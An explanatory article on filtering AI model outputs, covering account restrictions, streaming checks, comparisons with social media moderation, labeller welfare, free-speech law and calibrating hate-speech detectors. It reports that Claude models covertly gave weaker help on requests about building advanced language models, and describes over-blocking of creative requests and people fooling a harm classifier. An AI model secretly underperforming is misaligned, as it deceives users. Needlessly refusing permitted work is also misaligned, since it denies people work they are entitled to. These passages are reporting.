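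Restricting an account needs stronger evidence than blocking a single answer. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI completely blocks an individual user only for violations it has detected with high confidence, and it currently can't reverse such a block. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary restrictions for its most capable cybersecurity models once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a developer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the developer's whole organisation may lose access because of one user.

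Users can't report a false alarm they don't know about. In June 2026, Anthropic faced an outcry over a policy for its newest Claude models. When the models detected requests about developing advanced language models, they would give less effective help without telling the user. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic apologised and promised to visibly switch such requests to an older model. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

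### Filtering text as it appears

Streaming, the display of an answer while the model is still writing it, makes these decisions harder. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that operators risk displaying harmful text if they don't make users wait for a complete check.

AWS lets developers choose whether to scan text before sending it to the user. By default, its service holds each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a faster mode that sends chunks at once and scans them in the background. If the scan finds a violation, the service blocks later chunks, but the user may have already read the earlier ones. The faster mode can't mask private details, presumably because they would already be on the screen.

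Another option is to delay answers only in suspicious conversations. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer for extra checks if a user may be breaking its rules, and calls this a "lower-consequence intervention". The answer starts to appear only if it passes. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about a check doesn't mean the user has violated a policy.

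A company can also show an answer immediately and retract it if a later check fails. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that by then the harmful text has already reached the user. Retraction can limit how long an insult stays on the screen, but it does little about a leaked password or dangerous instructions, because the user may have copied them.

Li and colleagues built a monitor that checks an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stops the answer after judging a set number of tokens harmful. A lower number stops harmful answers sooner but interrupts more harmless ones. In tests, the monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after reading 18% of each answer on average. However, the researchers labelled the answers by majority vote of the Perspective API, OpenAI's classifier and Llama Guard, so the result partly measures agreement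 with older filters.

Checking an answer more often makes a false alarm more likely. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Successive checks of the same answer tend to give the same result, so the real figure would usually be lower, but the problem can still be severe.

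*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted a safe answer as a false positive if a guard flagged it at any point. On the paper's own test set, one version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.953 for complete answers, but it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point while they were incomplete. A version designed to check every token flagged only 13% of them, but it caught only 37% of the harmful answers within two sentences.

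The researchers' own filter, SentGuard, checks one sentence at a time. It holds back each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user notices a delay mainly at the start. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. One of the test sets came from the same dataset as SentGuard's training examples, which probably improved the results. At that false positive rate, the chatbot with 1,000,000 responses would interrupt about 74,000 acceptable answers, although everyday answers may be easier to judge than those in safety tests.

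*Predict, Don't React* proposes a filter that forecasts whether an answer will become harmful. This could prevent the user from seeing any harmful text, but the filter would sometimes have to stop an answer that contained no harmful text so far.

### The same model on a website and through an API

Companies can apply different safeguards to the same model depending on how people access it. Claude's apps switch models automatically after a flag, but developers using the API have to set this up themselves. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding product.

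*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the internet-freedom venue FOCI, tested whether such differences affect ordinary users. The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions and statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other topics such as violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, they sent each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the website and the API, collecting 400 responses. They added the same instruction to every prompt and started a new conversation for each prompt on the websites.

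Two of the researchers jointly judged which response in each pair was more "moderated", and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same separately. The researchers told the AI judges to count refusals, warnings, missing detail and a more cautious tone as moderation. They also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every attempt on safety grounds. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge found one response more moderated than the other. In the remaining pairs, the judges mostly found both responses equally moderated or neither moderated.

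| Judge | Gemini, website stricter | Gemini, API stricter | ChatGPT, website stricter | ChatGPT, API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The evidence that the websites are consistently stricter is weaker than Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The human judgements differ by only two pairs for each model, and chance could easily explain GPT-4o's results for ChatGPT. The large gaps come from Claude's judgements, which matched the researchers' on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. ChatGPT's answers also averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 from the API, so the website answers had more room for the warnings that counted as moderation.

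A separate classifier, which judged each response alone, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled fewer answers as moderated on the website (78%) than through the API (89%).

The study also can't show whether filters caused the differences. If Google's adjustable filters were already off by default in the API in October 2025, that could explain some of the gap the judges saw for Gemini. But the differences in length suggest that the companies also gave the models different instructions or settings on each interface. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't see the companies' systems, and they didn't include harmless questions for comparison. They recommend that anyone testing a model report the interface used.

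## How does filtering a model compare with moderating social media?

Social media companies had to choose thresholds and penalties for harmful content long before chatbots existed, and chatbot companies borrowed many of their methods. But the two jobs differ in whose words the company judges, who can read them and what harm a mistake can do. Some of these differences favour stricter rules for a model than for a platform, and others favour looser ones.

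### What carries over

Companies that filter generative models and companies that moderate social media both start with a written policy that lists forbidden content, and the lists look much alike. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research paper on image generators, treats input and output filters as a form of content moderation. Its definition of hateful content would suit a social media platform equally well. Someone has to decide what people shouldn't see before a classifier can look for it, and the paper calls this choice a "normative governance decision".

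Generative AI companies also enforce their rules in much the same way as social media platforms. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The policies for seven tools mentioned automated detectors, and those for five mentioned human reviewers. Like platforms, the companies can also warn, suspend or ban users.

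However, human reviewers have a smaller role with chatbots than on social media. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that a chatbot displays its answer immediately, so no moderator reviews the answer as it is generated. People do most of their work earlier, when they label the examples used to train a classifier.

### The people who label the data

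Labelling text to train a filter can harm the people who do it, because they have to read the material that the filter will later hide from others. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation published in Time that January, described the workers who labelled such material for OpenAI. The company wanted a detector for violence, hate speech and sexual abuse like the ones Facebook already had. It would check ChatGPT's output and help remove toxic text from the training data of future models.

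Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. Facebook used the same firm to train its own detection algorithms, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. About three dozen people worked on OpenAI's passages in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 at the time.

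Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70 and that workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. It said OpenAI's fee also covered overheads and supervisors. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time.

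Four interviews are too few to show how many of the workers suffered lasting harm, but platform moderators have reported similar effects. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo attributes this to the traumatic material, but Sama cited a separate pilot project in which OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories.

The documents also show that some labels were uncertain. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the file that Perrigo saw contains no reply. The worker may have had to guess, in which case the classifier was trained on that guess.

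### Where the two jobs differ

A platform judges what other people have written, usually after they post it, whereas a model's operator judges its own product's output before anyone reads it. This favours stricter filtering, because the operator can prevent the harm entirely and doesn't have to delete anything a person wrote. Yet 12 of the 14 company policies that Gao and colleagues read hold the user responsible for the output, which fits poorly with treating it as the operator's product. Users have less control over a model's answer than over their own posts, and can get a harmful answer without wanting one. The drawback of checking in advance is that an output filter usually has to decide within seconds, while a platform's moderator can spend time on a difficult post and read the replies.

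A social media post has an audience, often including the people it insults, while a chat with a model normally has one reader. An insult seen only by the person who requested it does less harm, which favours looser rules for offensive text. But privacy also removes the safeguard of other users, who can answer a hateful post but can't contradict a chatbot that repeats a stereotype to someone who already half believes it. A model prone to repeating stereotypes can do so in thousands of separate conversations.

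Wrongly blocking an answer usually does less damage than wrongly deleting a post. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that free speech is valuable mostly because it lets people communicate with others. Deleting a post takes away the writer's audience, as does "shadowbanning", in which a platform leaves a post online but stops recommending it. A chatbot's refusal still leaves users free to write and publish the same thing themselves. The system can also try again. For example, Hao and colleagues describe a rule that would make an image generator produce new pictures if the people in the first batch weren't varied enough.

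Wrongly blocking a chatbot's answer does less harm than wrongly deleting a post, which justifies a lower threshold, but the answer's smaller audience can cancel this out. Suppose a platform considers missing a hateful post three times as bad as wrongly deleting a post. By the formula in the previous section, it should remove any post whose probability of being hateful is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If wrongly blocking a chatbot's answer is only a third as bad as wrongly deleting a post, the threshold falls to 0.1. But if a hateful answer in a private chat also does only a third of the harm of a hateful public post, the threshold returns to 0.25.

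Social media platforms rely heavily on reports from bystanders, but a chat with a model has no bystanders. A user who asked for a racist rant and got one has no reason to report it. Most complaints would come from users whose harmless requests were blocked, so an operator that relied only on user reports would probably make its filter too lenient. The main exception is a hateful answer to an innocent question, which an offended user may well report. The lack of bystanders favours stronger automatic checks, and operators have to test the system themselves to find harmful outputs that the filter missed.

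Finally, much of the danger in a model's answers comes from information that people can use to do harm. A slur hurts the people who read or hear it, so the harm grows with the audience. Instructions for making a poison can kill people who never see them, even if only one person reads the answer, so the privacy of a chat is no reason to relax the rules on such content. Platforms carry dangerous instructions too, but a model can adapt them to the user's equipment and answer follow-up questions.

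### One hateful sentence in both systems

Suppose a man posts "Immigrants are vermin, and this town should drive them out" on a social media platform, under a news story about a new hostel. The post appears immediately, and a classifier scores it slightly below the threshold for automatic removal. A neighbour reports it, and the next day a moderator reads the thread, sees that the man means it and deletes the post. By then, several hundred people have read it, including some immigrants. The platform notifies the man, who may be able to appeal. If he had been quoting the sentence to condemn it, the moderator could have left it up.

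The man asks a chatbot for an angry post about the hostel. The input filter may block his request, the model may refuse because of its training, or the output filter may catch the post before he sees it. If any of these safeguards works, nobody else has read the post, and he has lost only something he could have written himself. If all three fail, he gets the post, and probably nobody will report it.

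Suppose a novelist asks the same chatbot for a speech by a bigoted landlord at a town meeting in the 1950s, and the model writes the same sentence. An output filter that checks only that sentence has to treat both users alike. A filter that also checks the request can make an exception for fiction, but then the man can claim to be writing a novel. Generating another answer doesn't help much either, because the novelist needs the landlord to say something bigoted.

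As with requests for dangerous technical help, the decision depends on how much harm would follow if the user were lying. Here the harm would be fairly small, since anyone can write such a sentence in a few seconds. It would be much greater if the user asked for a working nerve gas recipe for a thriller, because someone could use the recipe to make nerve gas.

If either user posts the sentence, the platform gets its own chance to stop it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 25 of 40 platforms explicitly explain how they treat AI-generated material that breaks their existing rules, and the general rules of the other 15 still apply to such material. The philosophers Fisher, Howard and Kira, whom Brown cites, think platforms should apply the same policy however someone made the content. Brown largely agrees, but adds that realistic fake videos are now so easy to make that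 platforms need some new rules for them. Hateful sentences don't need new rules for that reason, because people could always write them. The platform's check doesn't help if the man prints the sentence on a leaflet or mails it to an immigrant family.

### Explanations and appeals

Someone whose post is removed or whose answer is blocked may want to know why and to challenge the decision. Gao and colleagues found that AI tools offered little help with either. They collected most of the tools' policies in September 2024 and the rest that December.

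| What the policy contained | Tools (of 14) |
|---|---|
| A ban on getting around the tool's restrictions | 14 |
| Rules on what users may later do with the output | 12 |
| A way to report harmful output in general | 5 |
| A clear way to appeal without going to law | 5 |
| An invitation to give feedback on a questionable block | 3 |

Most of the appeals covered only account restrictions, so a user could do little about a single blocked answer. DreamStudio, an image generator, told unhappy users to try a different prompt. Platforms also set a poor standard, since a study of 43 of them, cited by Gao and colleagues, found no appeal for most kinds of moderation decision.

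To learn how users experienced these rules, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. The posts were about creative work with six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. All six blocked some clearly malicious requests, such as requests for pornography, scams or hate speech, and users of three tools praised the safeguards.

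Users of all six tools also complained that the safeguards ignored context, for example by treating horror stories as violence or romance as sexual content. One user couldn't use the word "headshot" to ask for a portrait. Another got a picture of the superheroes Nightwing and Starfire getting married, but not one of Batman and Catwoman.

Users of five of the tools found the explanations unclear. Many received only a general notice that they had broken a policy. Some asked the chatbot why and got an answer that made no sense. This would be expected when a separate filter makes the decision, because the chatbot may have no information except that the answer was blocked. Users of three tools complained about appeals, and one person waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account.

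The study can't show how often any of this happened, because searching for words like "censor" mostly finds people with a grievance. Users also can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training. One common complaint was that the tools made stories bland or relentlessly positive, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to training.

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues reported in October 2025 that several of the eight companies they examined explained refusals and allowed appeals against account suspensions. Alibaba and DeepSeek were much less open with users than the others.

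### Tracking changes in what models refuse

Outsiders can often see what a social media platform allows by looking at what stays online. But normally only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, so researchers have to send the same requests repeatedly to find out whether the rules have changed. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to do this. About every two weeks, it gives models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asks them to repeat each page.

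In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5% in English overall, but about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China. The researchers also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged 2.4% of them. More than four-fifths of its flags were for violence, and one flagged page described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

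Two changes stood out. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. OpenAI had announced neither change, and Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes.

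Both jumps involve very few pages. AI Watchman uses at most ten pages per topic, so the change is at most four pages for Israel and two for abortion. The researchers checked the abortion result by repeating some requests 100 times with GPT-4.1, whose refusals on the subject had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page, "Skilled worker". But it also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular tests, so a single request can easily give the wrong impression. There were also no repeated runs from before September for comparison.

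The test also measures whether a model will recite a text, which is narrower than whether it will discuss the subject. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although the model repeated many longer pages without objection. A model that won't recite a long article about abortion may still answer questions about the subject. OpenAI could settle such doubts more easily than outside researchers can. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* notes that most social media companies publish regular reports on their moderation, and suggests working out what would be a useful equivalent for generative AI.

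### Whose speech does a filter block?

When a platform deletes a post, the speaker is obvious. A chatbot's answer has three possible speakers, and Brown considers each of them.

The model is the least convincing candidate. A common argument is that only a conscious being can have interests of its own, and that AI systems aren't conscious and so have no rights to protect. Some philosophers reply that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. The legal scholar Garvey defends protecting some AI speech on the different ground that people also say many things without reflecting on them. Brown answers that people can still reflect on what they say and take it back, and doubts that AI systems can.

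The user has a better but still partial claim. Fisher argues that someone who types a prompt is not the sole author of the result, because they leave too many detailed choices to the model. This seems right for the man who asks for an angry post and never edits it, but is less clear for the novelist, who may rewrite the landlord's speech and publish it under her own name.

In the United States, the developer may have the strongest legal claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as a form of expression. By the same reasoning, a company expresses itself when it decides what its chatbot may say. Brown questions this because expressive conduct traditionally has to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and a rule that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual may not. If the developer's argument succeeds, it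 protects the filter but doesn't help a user whose answer was removed.

Users may have a right to receive a chatbot's output even if nobody is speaking. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court recognised that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa, but it let the refusal stand. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein infers that a government must justify restricting speech that people want to hear, even if the source has no rights. A law against chatbot answers that criticise the government would clearly harm users by keeping them from hearing such criticism.

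The interest in being well informed can also support the opposite policy. Brown notes that it might justify laws that stop chatbots from spreading false information or require them to present several views on a controversial question. Whether it does depends largely on whether one trusts government regulation of information more than competition between companies.

These arguments mostly limit governments, since the First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from filtering its own product. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that they limit governments too much. Texas and Florida have barred platforms from discriminating against posts based on viewpoint, while California and New York have required more moderation or more disclosure. Mei argues that current doctrine protects most AI-generated content and would probably defeat both kinds of law, because both interfere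 with a company's editorial choices. She considers this a failure of the doctrine and thinks it threatens to become "a generalized veto on governance itself".

### Should the rules be stricter than on a platform?

A company can lawfully choose strict rules and still be wrong to do so. The case for strictness is that the company made the product, a refusal silences nobody, and no bystander will report what the filter misses. The case against it is that the user asked for the text and is usually its only reader. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues add that hundreds of millions of people now use these systems to learn and write, so a refusal repeated across all their conversations can narrow public debate even if no posts are deleted.

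They measure companies' rules against international human rights law, while acknowledging that it doesn't bind companies and that its application to private chats is uncertain. The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document, lists six things to consider before treating hateful speech as a crime: the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. A chatbot's private answer has hardly spread at all, which suggests that a company should tolerate more in a chat than in a public post, at least until the user publishes the answer.

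Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also found the companies' written rules vague. Of the seven companies that had a policy on hate speech in mid-2025, only Mistral AI clearly listed the groups it protected, and none clearly explained what harm its policy was meant to prevent. A vague rule makes it hard to argue that a particular refusal was a mistake.

The models seem to treat text meant for an audience as riskier. The researchers gave each model 64 prompts. In 24 of them, they asked for the arguments behind a controversial view, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post, usually one promoting such a view. The table shows the share of prompts that each company's model answered.

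| Company | Arguments | Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 100% |
| Meta | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral AI | 100% | 93% |
| Google | 100% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 68% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 80% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 40% |

The Facebook prompts asked the model both to write for the public and to take a side, so the test can't separate the effect of an audience from the effect of advocacy. The researchers suspect that advocacy matters. Asking for a private letter that promotes the same view would help to distinguish the two effects.

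The case for filtering a model more strictly than a platform moderates posts looks weak for offensive but lawful text. The user asked for the text and could easily have written it without help, and a platform can still remove it if it is posted publicly. The case is much stronger for dangerous instructions, because the model supplies something the user lacks and a single reader is enough to cause harm. A company that is equally strict about both will probably refuse too many legitimate requests from people such as novelists, or give dangerous help to too many people who intend harm, such as poisoners.

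## How is a hate-speech detector turned into an output filter?

A company that already moderates comments can use the same hate-speech detector to check a chatbot's answers, because the detector accepts text from any source. For example, a newspaper that runs a classifier on readers' comments could also run it on the answers its chatbot gives to questions about the news. Connecting the two takes little work. It is harder to find out what the classifier's scores mean for text written by a chatbot, and to decide what happens when an answer fails the check.

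### Fitting the detector to the chatbot

The newspaper should start by comparing the detector's definition of hate with its own policy. Perspective, for example, measures toxicity, which only partly overlaps with hate speech. A filter based on toxicity could easily block "This recipe is idiotic garbage", which is rude but attacks nobody's identity, and pass "People of that faith shouldn't be allowed to teach", which attacks a group in calm language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and criticises researchers who measured toxicity but framed their questions in terms of hate speech. Perspective has a separate score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech.

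A detector's published definition can also differ from the one used to label its training data. Perspective's definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions accepted either reason alone. To check for such gaps, the newspaper can write a few dozen sentences that break each rule in its policy, along with acceptable ones that come close, and see how the detector scores them. Changing the threshold can't fix a mismatch between the detector and the policy. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, no threshold gave Perspective an F1 above 0.33 on tweets from Congress, measured against human labels for political incivility.

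Next, the newspaper has to cut each answer into pieces short enough for the detector to handle. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and its documentation didn't mention the limit. An answer could open with a harmless paragraph, continue with a racist one and still get a low score. The cuts should fall between sentences, because cutting a word in half can leave a fragment that looks like a swear word and sets off the classifier. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) noticed this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind study described below.

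Very short pieces lose their context. "They should all be sent back" is hateful if the previous sentence was about immigrants and harmless if it was about faulty toasters. It therefore helps to begin each piece with the last sentence of the previous one. The user's question can matter too. If a user asks whether the members of some group are stupid and the chatbot replies "Yes, all of them", the detector has nothing to find in the answer alone. Adding the question to the scored text would fix this case, but then a polite refusal of a hateful question could also get a high score.

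The newspaper then has to combine the pieces' scores into one score. An average hides isolated insults. If nine pieces score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the average is only 0.11. Taking the highest score avoids this, but long answers then cause more false alarms because they contain more pieces. The newspaper should therefore set its threshold using the combined scores of whole answers.

It also needs to set the threshold using labelled answers from its own chatbot. A threshold that suits readers' comments may not suit the chatbot, which probably swears less and writes longer answers. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's scores are based on the assumption of an even split between toxic and non-toxic text, which no real chatbot's output has. They also note that researchers often used thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting or justifying them.

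If hateful answers are rare, labelling a random sample would be wasteful, so the newspaper can label a larger share of the high-scoring answers and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the chatbot has written 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 score above 0.5. The newspaper labels 300 of these and 300 of the other 99,000. Each labelled answer stands for about 3.3 answers in the high-scoring group and 330 in the low-scoring group. If 60 of the labelled high-scoring answers and one of the labelled low-scoring answers are hateful, the newspaper would estimate that 200 hateful answers score above 0.5 and 330 score below it. Estimated recall at a threshold of 0.5 would be 200 / 530, or 38%. Without the one low-scoring example, the estimate would have been 100%. To measure recall with any confidence, the newspaper has to label many more low-scoring answers, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

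### Rechecking after a change

The newspaper has to repeat these tests whenever it changes the chatbot's model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ran nine guard models on answers from ten language models. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60% on answers from Llama 2 and 91% on answers from Starling. For the original Llama Guard, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 11 to 49 percentage points. Some of the variation in F1 may arise because some models produced less harmful text than others, and F1 usually falls when violations are rarer. Even so, an operator couldn't have predicted a guard's performance on one model from its performance on another.

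The detector can also change, sometimes without notice. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were identical. A filter that blocked texts scoring above 0.5 would have started passing nearly half of the fragments it had previously blocked. For public rankings of models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts, and a filter's operator could do the same to detect unannounced updates.

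Anyone who still filters with Perspective will have to replace it soon. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will keep the service active only until 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A newspaper that moves to another classifier needs to compare definitions, label answers and set a threshold again, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing from one classifier to another.

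### Regenerating rejected answers

Once the threshold is set, the newspaper can choose any of the actions described earlier, from a warning to a block. If it chooses regeneration, the second attempt may be acceptable because a language model's word choice is usually partly random.

If each sample passes the filter with probability a, all K samples fail with probability (1 − a)^K, so the chance that at least one passes is

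1 − (1 − a)^K

With a = 0.6 and K = 4, this is 1 − 0.4^4, or 97.4%. The system stops at the first sample that passes, so on average it generates only 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064, or about 1.6, samples per request.

For the other 2.6% of requests, the operator needs a fallback. The operator can return a refusal, which is the safest choice, or the lowest-scoring of the four samples, as DeepMind did in its study. With the second option, the user always gets an answer, but sometimes one that the filter has rejected.

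The formula assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate, but real prompts vary. Suppose half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.25. The average is still 0.6, but four attempts succeed almost every time for the easy prompts and only 68% of the time for the hard ones, or 84% overall. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example from mathematics, in which a small model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of at least one correct solution in ten attempts. The success rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a chatbot asked to continue a racist speech may fail the filter on every attempt.

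Attempts also need to differ from one another, which developers control through a setting called temperature. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next token, so four attempts may produce nearly the same rejected text.

A sample that passes may still be hateful. Suppose 60 of every 100 samples pass the filter, and one of those 60 is hateful text that the detector missed. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a good answer is the chance that something passes multiplied by the share of passing samples that are good. Here that is 97.4% × 59/60, or 95.8%. More attempts can raise this chance toward 98.3% but not above it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the same ceiling for any system that resamples until a checker accepts.

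Regeneration can expose users to more hate speech than blocking does. If the newspaper simply blocked rejected answers, 1% of requests in this example would give the user a hateful answer. With up to four attempts and a refusal as the fallback, the figure is 97.4% × 1/60, or 1.6%, because each replacement is another chance for the detector to miss hate speech. However, far fewer users go without an answer.

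Regeneration lets an operator use a much stricter threshold, because a false alarm only leads to another attempt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model continued pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier rejected any sentence in which a character seemed to get hurt. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that didn't make the stories noticeably worse, about 0.002. At that threshold, the final classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences but missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half, so the strict threshold barely reduced quality.

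The experiment also shows how much rejection rates vary between prompts. The classifiers rejected about 25% of randomly chosen texts, but 50% to 60% of the sentences the model proposed during regeneration, presumably because prompts that led to violence needed many more attempts. If 100 attempts produced nothing acceptable, the researchers counted that comparison as a loss for the filtered system.

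Stories suit this method unusually well because a story can continue in many harmless ways. A chatbot asked to explain the history of a slur has fewer options, since nearly every good answer contains the word that raises the score. The low miss rate also applied only to ordinary text. People trying to fool the final classifier, with a tool that suggested word changes, took an average of 26 minutes to find a violent sentence that it accepted.

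### DeepMind's test

Welbl and colleagues ran an early controlled test of an output filter for toxic language. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained only to continue web text. For the filter, they trained BERT, an older language model, on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The filter was therefore a toxicity detector rather than a hate-speech detector. The language model wrote up to four versions of each text, and the filter accepted the first that scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none did, it returned the version with the lowest score.

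The researchers measured the results with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (*REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, 2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them for toxicity with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the team picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut every sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts count as toxic themselves because Perspective scores them above 0.5.

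For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one. The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they make a model look much more toxic than a single continuation would. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a probability of 0.44 would mean that about 2.3% of individual continuations were toxic, and a probability of 0.05 would mean about 0.2%.

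The table shows the probability of toxicity with and without the output filter. The researchers repeated the test with texts of up to 100 tokens, because 20 tokens often give too little context to judge.

| Prompt | 20 tokens, no filter | 20 tokens, filter | 100 tokens, no filter | 100 tokens, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Non-toxic | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
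| None | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Expected maximum toxicity for the shorter texts fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on toxic prompts and from 0.47 to 0.25 on non-toxic ones. The filter probably did worse on toxic prompts because it more often rejected all four versions, and the system then had to return one of them anyway.

DeepMind sensibly used BERT to filter and Perspective to grade, since a filter graded by its own scores would look better than it is. Hartmann and colleagues describe how often researchers neglected this and used Perspective both to label their training data and to evaluate the result. However, DeepMind's two classifiers were only partly independent. Both learned from online comments, so the test can't detect hateful text that both miss.

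Welbl and colleagues also tested using Perspective to remove documents from the training data. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. Without an output filter, the resulting model had a probability of toxicity of 0.41 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones. The output filter on the ordinary model gave lower probabilities on both. Training on so little data also reduced the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of long-range understanding, from 50% to 35%. Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter gave lower probabilities of toxicity than either method alone, 0.08 on toxic prompts and 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

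### What human readers found

Because Perspective makes mistakes, the researchers also asked people to rate the texts. A pool of 49 raters judged 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three people per text. The researchers deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this. Every method also reduced toxicity in the human ratings, and the average ratings mostly put the methods in the same order as Perspective's scores. The output filter hardly affected writing quality, changing average ratings for grammar, clarity and fit with the prompt by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

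The raters often disagreed. Their reliability score was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The instructions didn't make clear how to rate several common cases, such as sarcasm, neutral reports about war and quotations of toxic text. A newspaper that labels its chatbot's answers will encounter all of these cases and should write rules for them before it sets a threshold.

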